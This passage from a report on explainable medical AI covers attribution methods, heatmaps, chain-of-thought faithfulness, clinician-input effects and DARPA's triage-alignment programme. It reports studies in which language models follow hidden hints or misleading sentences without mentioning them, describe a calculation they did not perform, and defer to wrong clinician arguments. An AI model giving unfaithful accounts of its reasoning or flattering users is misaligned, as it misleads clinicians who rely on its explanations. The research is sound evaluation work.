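| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 65% | 55% | 60% |

All three give this patient 30 points for blood pressure and 20 for lactate. With normal lactate, her predicted risk would fall to 30 per cent in the first model and 40 per cent in the second, but rise to 65 per cent in the third.

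Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and, when a model simply adds separate effects, give each feature a share that depends only on its own effect. If the model is as flexible as a typical neural network, someone who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of predicting better than chance whether raising a feature would raise the output. This is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to simple linear models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again.

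Attributions also do not reliably identify causes. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose starts at 85, each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and diabetes adds 40, with some random variation. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing, but eating 100 grams of carbohydrate would explain it equally well. For the same glucose reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when the patient has eaten more, so carbohydrate gets a negative attribution. A reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's corrected method gives breakfast no importance, but someone must first supply a diagram of causes and effects.

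*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can also divide credit for a prediction arbitrarily between related measurements, such as creatinine and eGFR, two measures of kidney function. A clinician might then see two small contributions and overlook how much kidney function mattered.

Attributions also do not indicate what to do. An attribution of thirty points to low blood pressure looks the same whether the patient is bleeding or has a failing heart, although fluids that help a bleeding patient may harm one with a failing heart.

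### Heatmaps

A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image. It colours the regions that most affected the output. One method covers each part of the image in turn and records how far the model's score falls. Another common method, Grad-CAM, measures how sensitive the score is to activity in different regions of a later layer of the network.

A heatmap shows a radiologist which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that part was responsible. A bright patch over the heart might reflect an enlarged heart or a pacemaker wire.

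*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says that a faithful heatmap should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. To test a heatmap, researchers can replace the network's learned numbers with random ones. If the heatmap barely changes, it probably traced outlines in the image rather than showing what the network had learned. Researchers can also delete regions from the scan, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, and see how quickly the network's score falls. But a scan with a black square in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Training a new network on images with the bright regions removed reduces this problem. When researchers did that, several heatmap methods ranked regions little better than chance.

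*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. It checked whether the maps overlapped radiologists' boxes more than misplaced ones, whether they matched abnormalities that radiologists had outlined, and whether covering the image patches that were brightest on the map changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

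Only the last of these tests measures faithfulness directly. If a network bases its answer on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap should highlight the label. It would then fail both comparisons with radiologists, though it would be very useful to anyone deciding whether to use the network.

### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual can also be a sentence about the patient herself. If a hospital moves patients to intensive care when their predicted risk exceeds 50 per cent, the patient with two findings might get the explanation "with normal lactate, your risk would be 30 per cent and you would stay on the ward".

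Brown and colleagues used a method called CoMTE, which, like Keane and Smyth's, takes values from other patients. It looks for the fewest replacements that would move the patient out of the riskiest 5 per cent. For one patient, the replacements lowered her heart rate, her breathing rate and the oxygen she was receiving, and raised her blood pressure.

Anyone can test such an explanation by running the model on the altered patient data. An explanation that passes can still be incomplete, because normal blood pressure would also have kept the patient in the first example on the ward. Such an explanation is also not medical advice. Turning down the oxygen for Brown and colleagues' patient might lower her predicted risk while making her condition worse. The model probably associates extra oxygen with danger because staff give it to people who are already struggling to breathe.

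A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the model's output the same. Brown and colleagues produced rules with a method called Anchors. For one patient, the conditions were lactate above 1.4 at about 20 hours and, at about 26 hours, more than 21 per cent oxygen, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. While these hold, changing the patient's other readings is unlikely to take her out of the high-risk group. A busy clinician can therefore see which new results to ignore when predicting the model's output.

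To test a rule, researchers keep its conditions fixed, vary the other inputs and count how often the prediction changes. The result depends on which variations they try, and some may describe patients who couldn't exist. The rule also doesn't cover a patient who narrowly misses one condition, for example because their heart rate is one beat per minute too low.

### Prototypes and twins

Some methods explain neural networks with examples. A prototype network learns a limited set of examples in training, often small regions of real images, and scores a new image by how closely its parts match them. For a chest X-ray, it might show a hazy patch next to a similar patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia, along with how much that match added to the score.

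The display is faithful in that the match does contribute to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the network treats the two patches as alike. Researchers can test this by changing one property of the patch at a time. If a small change in brightness lowers the match more than removing the haze does, the network is comparing exposure, and a radiologist who assumed it was comparing lungs would be wrong. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between human and machine similarity in their work on X-rays.

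A twin system pairs the original network, unchanged, with a case-based system that uses the same data. The network produces the decision, and the case-based system finds similar past cases to show the operator. To bring the case-based system's measure of similarity closer to the network's, designers can use the network's feature attributions as weights. For the patient with 30 points for blood pressure and 20 for lactate, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. Any error in the attributions then affects which cases the operator sees.

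The retrieved case plays no part in the network's decision, so researchers need to check how well the network and its case-based twin agree. They can run the network on the retrieved case, or run the twin alone on new patients and compare its answers with the network's. If the two agree often, the twin is a good guide to the network's decisions, though they could still reach the same answers in different ways.

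Examples may be worth this effort. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with clinicians. In several of them, examples were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures. The effect of heatmaps and other attributions on decisions was less clear.

### The written reasoning of language models

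A language model can justify its answers without extra software, because it writes reasons the same way it writes any other text. These written reasons have become the most common form of justification from an AI. Many models also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because each new word depends on the words before it.

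But this process does not ensure that the words describe the calculation that produced them. In training, the model learned which reasons people usually give for which conclusions, so it can write good reasons for an answer it reached in another way.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the model's internal calculation as it added 36 and 59, and found that part of it relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

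Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for faithful reasoning. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasons, the reasoning should include every important cause, and the steps should follow from one another. They concede that the last isn't strictly necessary, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its mistakes. They also used a language model to sort the claims in 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked.

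Researchers can test a model's medical reasoning by removing information the model cites and asking again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, and required each model to support its reasoning steps with phrases from the question. When the researchers blanked out these phrases one at a time, the answer changed only about 10 per cent of the time. Blanking a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, but this comparison rests on very few questions, since ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers.

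A reasoning step can matter even if removing it doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack and a blood test that shows heart damage. A doctor who used all three would still diagnose a heart attack if any one of them were missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters.

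*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions. Only 23.3 per cent of the medical concepts that the models cited changed the answer when removed. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited the facial features and the heart defect, but only the heart defect changed its answer when removed. The test also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that affected the answer, although this was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as the paper presents it, so it's unclear what the researchers removed.

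Correct answers scored lower on this test than incorrect ones, at 21 and 40 per cent. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. But an easy case may contain several clues that each point to the right answer, so editing one may not change the answer, while an unsure model may change its answer after almost any edit. Their data also fit this explanation, because models scored lower on questions that they answered consistently. The score seems to reflect both unfaithful reasoning and the model's confidence.

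Hints provide a cleaner test because the researchers know what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a false hint such as "the correct answer is option B", the models chose the wrong option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The position of the correct answer in earlier examples had little effect here, although older studies had found that it could also sway models.

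In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave false medical evidence for a wrong answer or merely asserted that the answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the model's response to the user mentioned the misleading sentence.

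| Model | Chose the wrong answer: false evidence | Chose the wrong answer: bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion had more influence and was mentioned less often in the response. The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence 81 to 98 per cent of the time, much more often than the responses did. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for corrupted decisions. With guidance and a full trace, it caught 78 per cent of them at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but it never caught more than 32 per cent from the response alone. Companies usually withhold the full traces of their best models, so a clinician gets the less informative text.

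The same gap appears outside medicine. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that, across 12 models, about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces mentioned a hint but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. Such figures vary greatly with the method. An earlier experiment that Barez and colleagues cite found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints about 39 per cent of the time, whereas *Lie to Me*, which searched for keywords, found acknowledgements in 95.5 per cent of the model's traces.

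If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint, that doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a huge calculation must leave things out. They tested small models on general knowledge questions that came with hints, such as a professor's opinion. Given 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90 per cent of the time, though repeated attempts helped little when the hint was hidden in formatting. They also found that a hint could still influence the answer through reasoning that didn't mention it.

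Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same in medicine. They took 40 traces that led to the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence, removed that sentence from the original question, and pasted in the opening parts of each trace. The more of the trace they included, the more likely the model was to give the wrong answer. The written reasoning therefore affected the result and carried the bias, even though the bias was never stated. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's point about faithfulness, but it is of little help to a clinician, who normally sees one explanation and can't tell what is missing.

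She can still use the reasons as a list of things to check. If the text mentions a swollen leg, she can look at the leg. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, because steps that resemble human thought make them more likely to defer to the system. That seems too strict when the reasons point to evidence she can check at the bedside, but it is better advice for someone deciding whether to let the system act alone.

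### When the second opinion has read the first

Clinicians write comments to an AI such as "I think this is a clot in the lung", rather than "the correct answer is option B". *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how such comments affect a model's recommendations. The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, some at several reasoning settings, giving 21 versions in all. Each version first assessed each case without clinician input, then received the same case with a simulated clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

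After the models received an expert's notes, the share of runs that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent. For next steps, it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. The correct diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often, but it was also in the expert's notes, so some of this gain came from copying.

Notes from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis had the opposite effect. The correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, with a fall of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. These notes also contained harmful suggestions, and on average the models repeated 32 per cent of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. Keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs cut this to about 5 per cent, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

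A second opinion is valuable because it may be right where the first is wrong. If the AI has already read the clinician's opinion, it may just be repeating her view when it agrees. Lopez and colleagues tested this by arguing with the models. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100 per cent of the time when the clinician was right and the model was wrong, and 97 per cent of the time when the model was right and the clinician's argument was plausible but wrong. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence of who was right. Versions of GPT-5 with more reasoning switched about 27 per cent of the time in the first situation and 6 or 7 per cent in the second. Their agreement was better evidence, since they were roughly four times as likely to switch when the clinician was right, but they also rejected most of her valid corrections.

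For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's assessment before entering the clinician's. The clinician would also need to write down her own view before reading the AI's, so that it doesn't influence hers. Keeping the two apart may be difficult in practice. For example, a dispatcher who types "probably drunk" into an emergency log that the AI also reads has already influenced its output. When the clinician can't avoid this, stating her doubt helps. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered much of the lost accuracy without removing the benefit of good advice.

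### Sources and retrieved records

A language model can also cite guidelines, research or patient records. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The operator can then check a claim against a source the model didn't write.

Retrieval can also keep answers closer to the evidence. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* found that retrieval raised the average faithfulness score from 3.7 to 4.5. This score measured agreement with the source material, not with how the model reached its answer. A model could select a treatment first and then find a guideline that supports it. Researchers can test for this by removing the guideline and asking again.

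A genuine source may be wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that doctors sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. An AI that cites the latest note would then be citing a real source for a wrong diagnosis. The apparent speaker also matters. In their experiment, a bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient. This protects the model from a patient's mistakes, but could be dangerous if the patient is correcting the record.

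Citations also help only if someone checks them. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. A medic treating a wound is unlikely to check more often, but she might read the one sentence that supports the system's advice if the system displays it.

### Should the model itself be readable?

All these problems arise because people try to explain a model that they can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers should instead build readable models, such as a short points score or a small decision tree. The operator can then follow the actual calculation without relying on a separate explanation that might not match it. The philosopher Alex John London argues that patients benefit more from accuracy proven in careful tests than from readable models. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications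 on explainability in medicine and found no consensus and no movement towards one.

London's side points out that doctors already rely on things they don't fully understand. They prescribe metformin for diabetes because trials show it works, although its mechanism is still partly unclear. Choosing a less accurate model also harms patients. If an opaque system misses five cardiac arrests in every hundred and a readable one misses eight, choosing the readable one means missing three more in every hundred.

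Critics reply that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to another hospital better than a model's accuracy does. They cite an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease. It beat specialists during development but couldn't grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen answer that an explanation wouldn't have solved that problem. Clinicians need to know how developers tested the model and whether the training data included patients like theirs, and developers can disclose both even when the model is opaque.

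Rudin's best reply is to reject the trade-off. She argues that complex models often score well because of quirks in the test data, while medical knowledge and a simpler design can make a readable model more reliable in new settings. A hospital can check this by testing both kinds of model on its own patients. Readable models seem more likely to match complex ones on a table of vital signs than on scans or recorded speech, where it is hard to specify the relevant features in advance.

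If a system is right 95 times in 100, the operator can't tell from that average whether this patient is one of the other five. With a short points score, she might notice that it counted a faulty blood pressure reading. Those who side with London can reply that an unfaithful explanation of an opaque model could mislead her about whether its prediction is right for this patient, so she may be better off with a well-tested prediction and no explanation. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque systems convincing when those systems act alone, but not when a clinician weighs their advice with other evidence.

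Both sides mostly discuss decisions that have a right answer, where people can place some trust in an opaque system if it makes few mistakes. Accuracy tests cannot settle the order of the three casualties, but with a readable model the medic can at least look for the priority behind the advice.

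## How can an AI be built to decide as a particular medic would?

A readable model can show the medic which priority put the leg wound first, but she may not share that priority. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme instead measure how a particular medic decides, then build software to make the choices she would make. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the programme's hypothesis that people will be more willing to hand difficult decisions to an AI if it can be aligned with them. It also says, two years into the work, that researchers still need to understand what to align the AI to.

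### The programme and its teams

DARPA split the work so that the companies building the AI do not also test it. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology find ways to measure decision-makers. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the decision-making systems, and CACI International runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on policy, law and ethics.

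The programme manager, Matt Turek, expected difficult triage decisions to need methods that don't rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Of the two teams building systems, Parallax, working with Drexel University and others, combined case-based reasoning with simulation, while Kitware used instructions and examples to steer language models that other companies had already trained.

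DARPA planned two phases, the first on triage in small units far from a hospital and the second on mass-casualty events. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* says the Parallax team planned to match a group of trusted decision-makers first and a single person later. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that the second phase began in April 2025 and took the programme into cybersecurity. This phase aims to delegate decisions without a person reviewing each one. Its target is for people to prefer an aligned system to an unaligned one 85 per cent of the time, up from a target of 60 per cent.

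### Turning priorities into numbers

The teams changed their list of decision-maker attributes several times. The table shows six from the triage work. The first two come from *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), and the other four from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

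| Attribute | A medic who scores high | A medic who scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives saved | Treats the people most likely to survive, to save as many as possible | Goes to the most critically injured person |
| Quality of life | Favours people likely to function well afterwards | May favour people with severe, lasting impairments |
| Merit | Gives less priority to someone responsible for the incident | Ignores who was to blame |
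| Affiliation | Favours members of her own unit | Ignores which unit or side a casualty belongs to |
| Personal safety | Protects herself first when there is danger | Accepts danger to reach casualties |
| Search or stay | Leaves to look for more casualties | Stays with the patients she has |

Researchers measure an attribute by giving the medic a series of short scenario questions called probes. One of Cohn and colleagues' probes on the number of lives saved shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. Each answer has a score on the attribute, so a set of answers indicates how she tends to choose.

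This assumes that the tendency is stable. Cohn and colleagues argue that it can be stable even when behaviour changes. A medic who cares most about the number of lives saved may start with the casualties most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough people are safe. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher could attribute almost any inconsistent answer to circumstances. Their first study can't settle whether the tendency is stable. Its ten participants, some of them laypeople, gave answers that clustered on three attributes.

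A better test is whether the answers predict what a medic does in a different setting. McVay and colleagues report that their written assessments predicted participants' behaviour in a virtual-reality incident where they could move freely, including the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat.

Participants also have to understand a question before their answer can reveal their priorities. In an early trial, people often lacked the information to apply their usual strategy. Soar Technology's team then added an injury severity score for each casualty, calculated from the visible vital signs. Without the score, a medic who misjudges which casualty is most likely to survive would seem to care less about saving lives.

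### Parallax: rating options by past cases

The Parallax team calls its system the Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* (Molineaux, Weber and colleagues) applies it to simulated triage, and *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm step by step.

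Before anyone uses the system, the software builds its case base from scenario questions with known answers. Each case holds the situation, the decision, the results of several analyses of that decision, and the attribute level that the decision expressed. The software then learns from these cases how much weight to give each feature when it compares them. For a new situation, it works as follows:

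1. List the possible actions.
2. Analyse each action by simulation, quick rules and diagnosis.
3. For each action, retrieve the most similar stored cases and take a weighted average of their attribute levels.
4. Choose the action whose average is closest to the medic's own level.

Suppose the three nearest cases for each action count for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the average, and the attribute is the number of lives saved. For the medic's three casualties, the calculation might look like this:

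| Action | Levels in the three nearest cases | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the leg wound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| Finish dressing the chest wound | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Treat the head injury | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.13 |

For a medic whose level is 0.8, the system treats the leg. For one at 0.3, it finishes treating the chest wound, and for one at 0.1, it moves to the head injury. The system uses past cases to work out what kind of medic would choose each action, rather than copying the decision from the nearest case.

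The medical features alone would give too little to compare, so the analyses in step 2 add more. Rauch and colleagues chose methods that imitate how people think under pressure. The first, a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly simulates what may follow an action. On each run, the software picks further actions, fills in unknown facts, such as whether the chest wound is bleeding internally, and works out the resulting state of the casualties. If the soldier with the chest wound dies in 12 of 100 runs after the medic leaves him, the software puts his risk of death at 12 per cent. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, such as how often wounds like his bleed internally.

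A medic with half a minute to decide doesn't weigh everything she could know, so an AI meant to decide as she would can use heuristic rules, which need fewer facts and give a quicker judgement. For example, a rule might compare casualties on breathing alone, and use bleeding only to break a tie.

Event-based diagnosis estimates facts about a casualty that no one has measured. It uses a memory of individual past events, grouped under more general patterns, with each event and pattern stored as a Bayesian network, a set of facts linked by probabilities. The software can match a new casualty to the closest pattern and use it to estimate the missing facts. For example, a fast pulse after an explosion might raise the estimated chance of internal bleeding.

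The system's justification, which includes the context and weighted factors, also draws on these results. For the leg wound, the context might be one medic with three casualties. The fast bleeding and the good odds with a tourniquet would count in favour, and the half-dressed chest wound would count against.

### Kitware: steering a language model

Kitware first tried telling a language model what kind of person to be. In work by Hu and colleagues, cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each answer clearly showed a high or low level of one of six attributes. The attributes were utilitarianism, fairness, continuing care, protocol focus (sticking to the rules even when that seems wasteful), risk aversion, and moral desert, which resembles merit in the table above. A prompt then defined the attribute and described how someone high or low in it behaves.

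Language models give varying answers to the same question, and they are also biased. Hu and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times, five with the prompt for the target and five with the opposite prompt. Each answer under the target prompt added a vote for the chosen patient, and each answer under the opposite prompt subtracted one. Suppose the target is high fairness. The model picks patient A three times and patient B twice under the high-fairness prompt, and picks A all five times under the low-fairness prompt. A ends with 3 − 5 = −2 votes and B with 2 − 0 = 2, so the system treats B. The subtraction removes the model's bias towards A, which was present under both prompts.

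The effect was large for the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often it picked the answer that matched the target.

| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No target given | 49% | 51% |
| Prompt only | 80% | 76% |
| Prompt and votes | 83% | 86% |

A model that ignores the target scores about 50 per cent, since an answer that matches "high" fails to match "low". One of the four models, Falcon, barely improved. Newer models did not do better with the prompt alone. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on the same scenarios and found averages between 66 and 75 per cent.

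These figures are not very precise, because only three of the 62 scenarios test protocol focus and only six test fairness. *DecisionFlow*, by an outside group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also reports frequent labelling errors, which they corrected before expanding the set to 200 scenarios. On the new set, GPT-4o with repeated sampling matched high targets 89 per cent of the time but low ones only 49.5 per cent. A model may therefore be much better at imitating a medic who values fairness than one who doesn't.

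A prompt that says "high" or "low" also can't distinguish a medic at 0.9 on an attribute from one at 0.6. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full Kitware's later method, in which the language model only rates the options and doesn't choose between them. The model receives a definition of one attribute and the five most similar scenarios from a training set, with their ratings. It considers all the options together, writes out its reasoning, and then scores each option. The software usually repeats this five times and averages the scores. It then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option nearest the medic's target.

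In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues give an example about favouring one's own side. Patient A is a soldier from the medic's unit with serious internal injuries. Patient B is an enemy with a severe thigh wound. Under the rules of engagement, the medic is to treat American and other casualties neutrally. Without a target score for ingroup bias, the model cites those rules and chooses to treat B. With a target of 90 out of 100, the model scores treating A at 100 and treating B at 0. A is 10 points from the target and B is 90 away, so the system chooses to treat A.

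The calculation worked as its designers intended and produced a decision to put a comrade first despite an order to be neutral. Cohn and colleagues see this danger in personalised systems generally. An AI matched to a medic with a strong preference for quality of life could push severely disabled patients down the list. Cohn's team recommends that official medical standards limit any personal profile. In practice, the software would have to rule out some options before comparing the rest with the medic's target.

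With several attributes, the software measures the straight-line distance between the medic's targets and each option's scores. If a medic's targets are 0.8 for lives saved and 0.2 for affiliation, and treating the leg scores 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. If finishing treatment of the comrade's chest wound scores 0.3 and 0.8, its distance is √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78. This method counts both attributes equally, even when one is hardly at stake. For the second phase, Kitware added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the decision.

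In triage scenarios, the rating method raised the average alignment score by 31 per cent over the same kind of model without a target. McVay and colleagues report that CACI's evaluation team found aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than unaligned ones on all four attributes tested. This also held when the targets were real participants' profiles covering all four attributes at once, and when the systems used different language models.

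Kitware's later method and Parallax's both rate the options using similar past examples, then choose the option whose rating is closest to the medic's. The main difference is that Kitware's uses a language model to produce the ratings, while Parallax's uses a weighted average of cases.

Mainali and colleagues compared Parallax, a case-based algorithm, with Kitware's earlier method of prompting language models, using choices between health insurance plans. They invented three buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and gave each system the same 1,000 test questions for each buyer. Parallax matched the buyers about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, and slightly better for the buyer with a tolerance of 0.5. But it had learned from 5,000 labelled examples that the language models didn't have. Such examples are scarce in triage, so the language models would probably have the advantage there.

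### What the stated reasons are worth

Both teams promise the medic reasons as well as decisions. How well those reasons reflect what happened inside the system depends on the design, and Kitware's first method does worst. It takes a vote among ten answers, half of them written under the opposite instructions, then shows the medic one piece of reasoning picked at random from those that agree with the winner. She can't tell whether the split was 5–0 or narrow, or whether the model's answers favored the other choice before the software subtracted the opposing votes. Hu and colleagues found, though, that making the model write its reasons first generally improved its choices, so the text probably has some effect on the answer.

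An example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows how convincing the result can be. A car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. Without a target, the model chooses to treat the thief first and cites his injuries. With a target of high moral desert, it chooses the other person and cites their greater "moral merit". The reason changed with the decision, as it should if it is faithful, but this would also happen if the model had only learned what people who give moral desert high weight tend to say.

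The rating method gives the medic more that she can check. If she can see the scores and the target, she can repeat the last step and confirm that 100 is nearer to 90 than 0 is. This part of the explanation is exactly faithful, and it shows which priority settled the choice. The explanation of where the 100 came from is less certain, because the language model wrote it and it has all the weaknesses of such text. Still, a medic can judge for herself whether treating a comrade before an enemy shows strong ingroup bias. Subtler attributes, such as risk aversion, would be harder to check.

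*DecisionFlow* takes a similar approach with more detail. A language model fills in a table of options and relevant facts, gives each fact a weight, and drops those that hardly matter. The system chooses the option with the highest total, and the model then writes an explanation from the table. Chen and colleagues call the explanation faithful, but that word fits the table better than the prose, because the model writes the prose after the choice and could misdescribe it.

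Parallax's system seems the most transparent. Rosina Weber, who leads the Drexel group, expects its clear justifications to make people more willing to delegate. She is right about the retrieved cases, which determine each option's rating.

The list of factors for and against is more doubtful. Mainali and colleagues' algorithm uses a 12 per cent risk of death to match an action to past actions with a similar risk, and the attribute levels of those past actions then determine the decision. A justification that lists the risk as a factor against the action would therefore describe a weighing of pros and cons that never took place. The learned weights can be misread in the same way. A high weight on blood pressure may mean only that blood pressure helps the software find cases with similar attribute levels, whatever its medical importance. Rauch and colleagues say that their analyses help to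 provide "plausible justifications", but a list of factors for and against can be plausible without showing how the software reached its decision.

The attribute levels in the cases also need explaining. Scientists at BBN and Soar Technology wrote the functions that assigned them. When the tablet shows the medic a past decision rated 0.9 for saving lives, that rating is a researcher's interpretation of what the earlier medic did, and the earlier medic may have had a different reason.

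In both designs, the final step also compares only priorities, so it can miss that an option is medically unsound, and neither kind of justification would reveal this. Stopping the bleeding from the leg wound with a tourniquet and covering the wound with a loose bandage both put the leg first. The two options might therefore get nearly the same rating, and the final step wouldn't reliably prefer the tourniquet. Someone has to make sure that every option is medically sound before the software starts matching.

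### Scoring the match

An alignment score measures how closely an AI's choices match one person's attributes. Kitware's triage work uses a simple version, which is 1 minus the distance between the person's target and the average attribute level of the AI's choices. If the medic's target is 0.8 and the AI's choices average 0.6, the distance is 0.2 and the score is 0.8.

But comparing averages can be misleading. Suppose a medic scores 0 on half the questions and 1 on the other half, perhaps because she prioritizes saving the most people except when a child is among the wounded. Her average is 0.5. An AI that always picks a middling option also averages 0.5, so it gets a perfect score even though it never chooses as she would.

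Soar Technology's team found a different problem with single-number targets. Scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions the researchers had designed to be perfectly aligned. The team couldn't use these scores to study whether a better match increases trust, because perfect and mediocre matches scored about the same. The scores spread out when the researchers described each person by a distribution, meaning how often she chooses at each level, so they used distributions from then on.

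To compare two distributions, Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have nothing in common. The simplest case has two kinds of choice, one that saves the most lives and one that doesn't. If someone makes the first kind with probability *p*, the uncertainty about her next choice is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

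This is 1 bit for someone who chooses either way equally often, and 0 for someone who always chooses the same way. For a medic with probability *p* and an AI with probability *q*, the divergence is the uncertainty of the two mixed together, minus the average of their separate uncertainties:

*D* = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2

Take a medic who favours saving the most lives in 80 per cent of her choices, so that *H*(0.8) = 0.722.

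| The AI favours saving the most lives in | Mixed share | Uncertainty of the mixture | Average of the two uncertainties | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of choices | 80% | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 50% of choices | 65% | 0.934 | 0.861 | 0.07 bits |
| 20% of choices | 50% | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.28 bits |

The third AI is twice as far from the medic as the second, at 60 points rather than 30, but its divergence is almost four times as large because the measure increases disproportionately for large differences. A lower divergence means a closer match, so researchers have to reverse it, for instance by subtracting it from 1, to get a score that rises with alignment.

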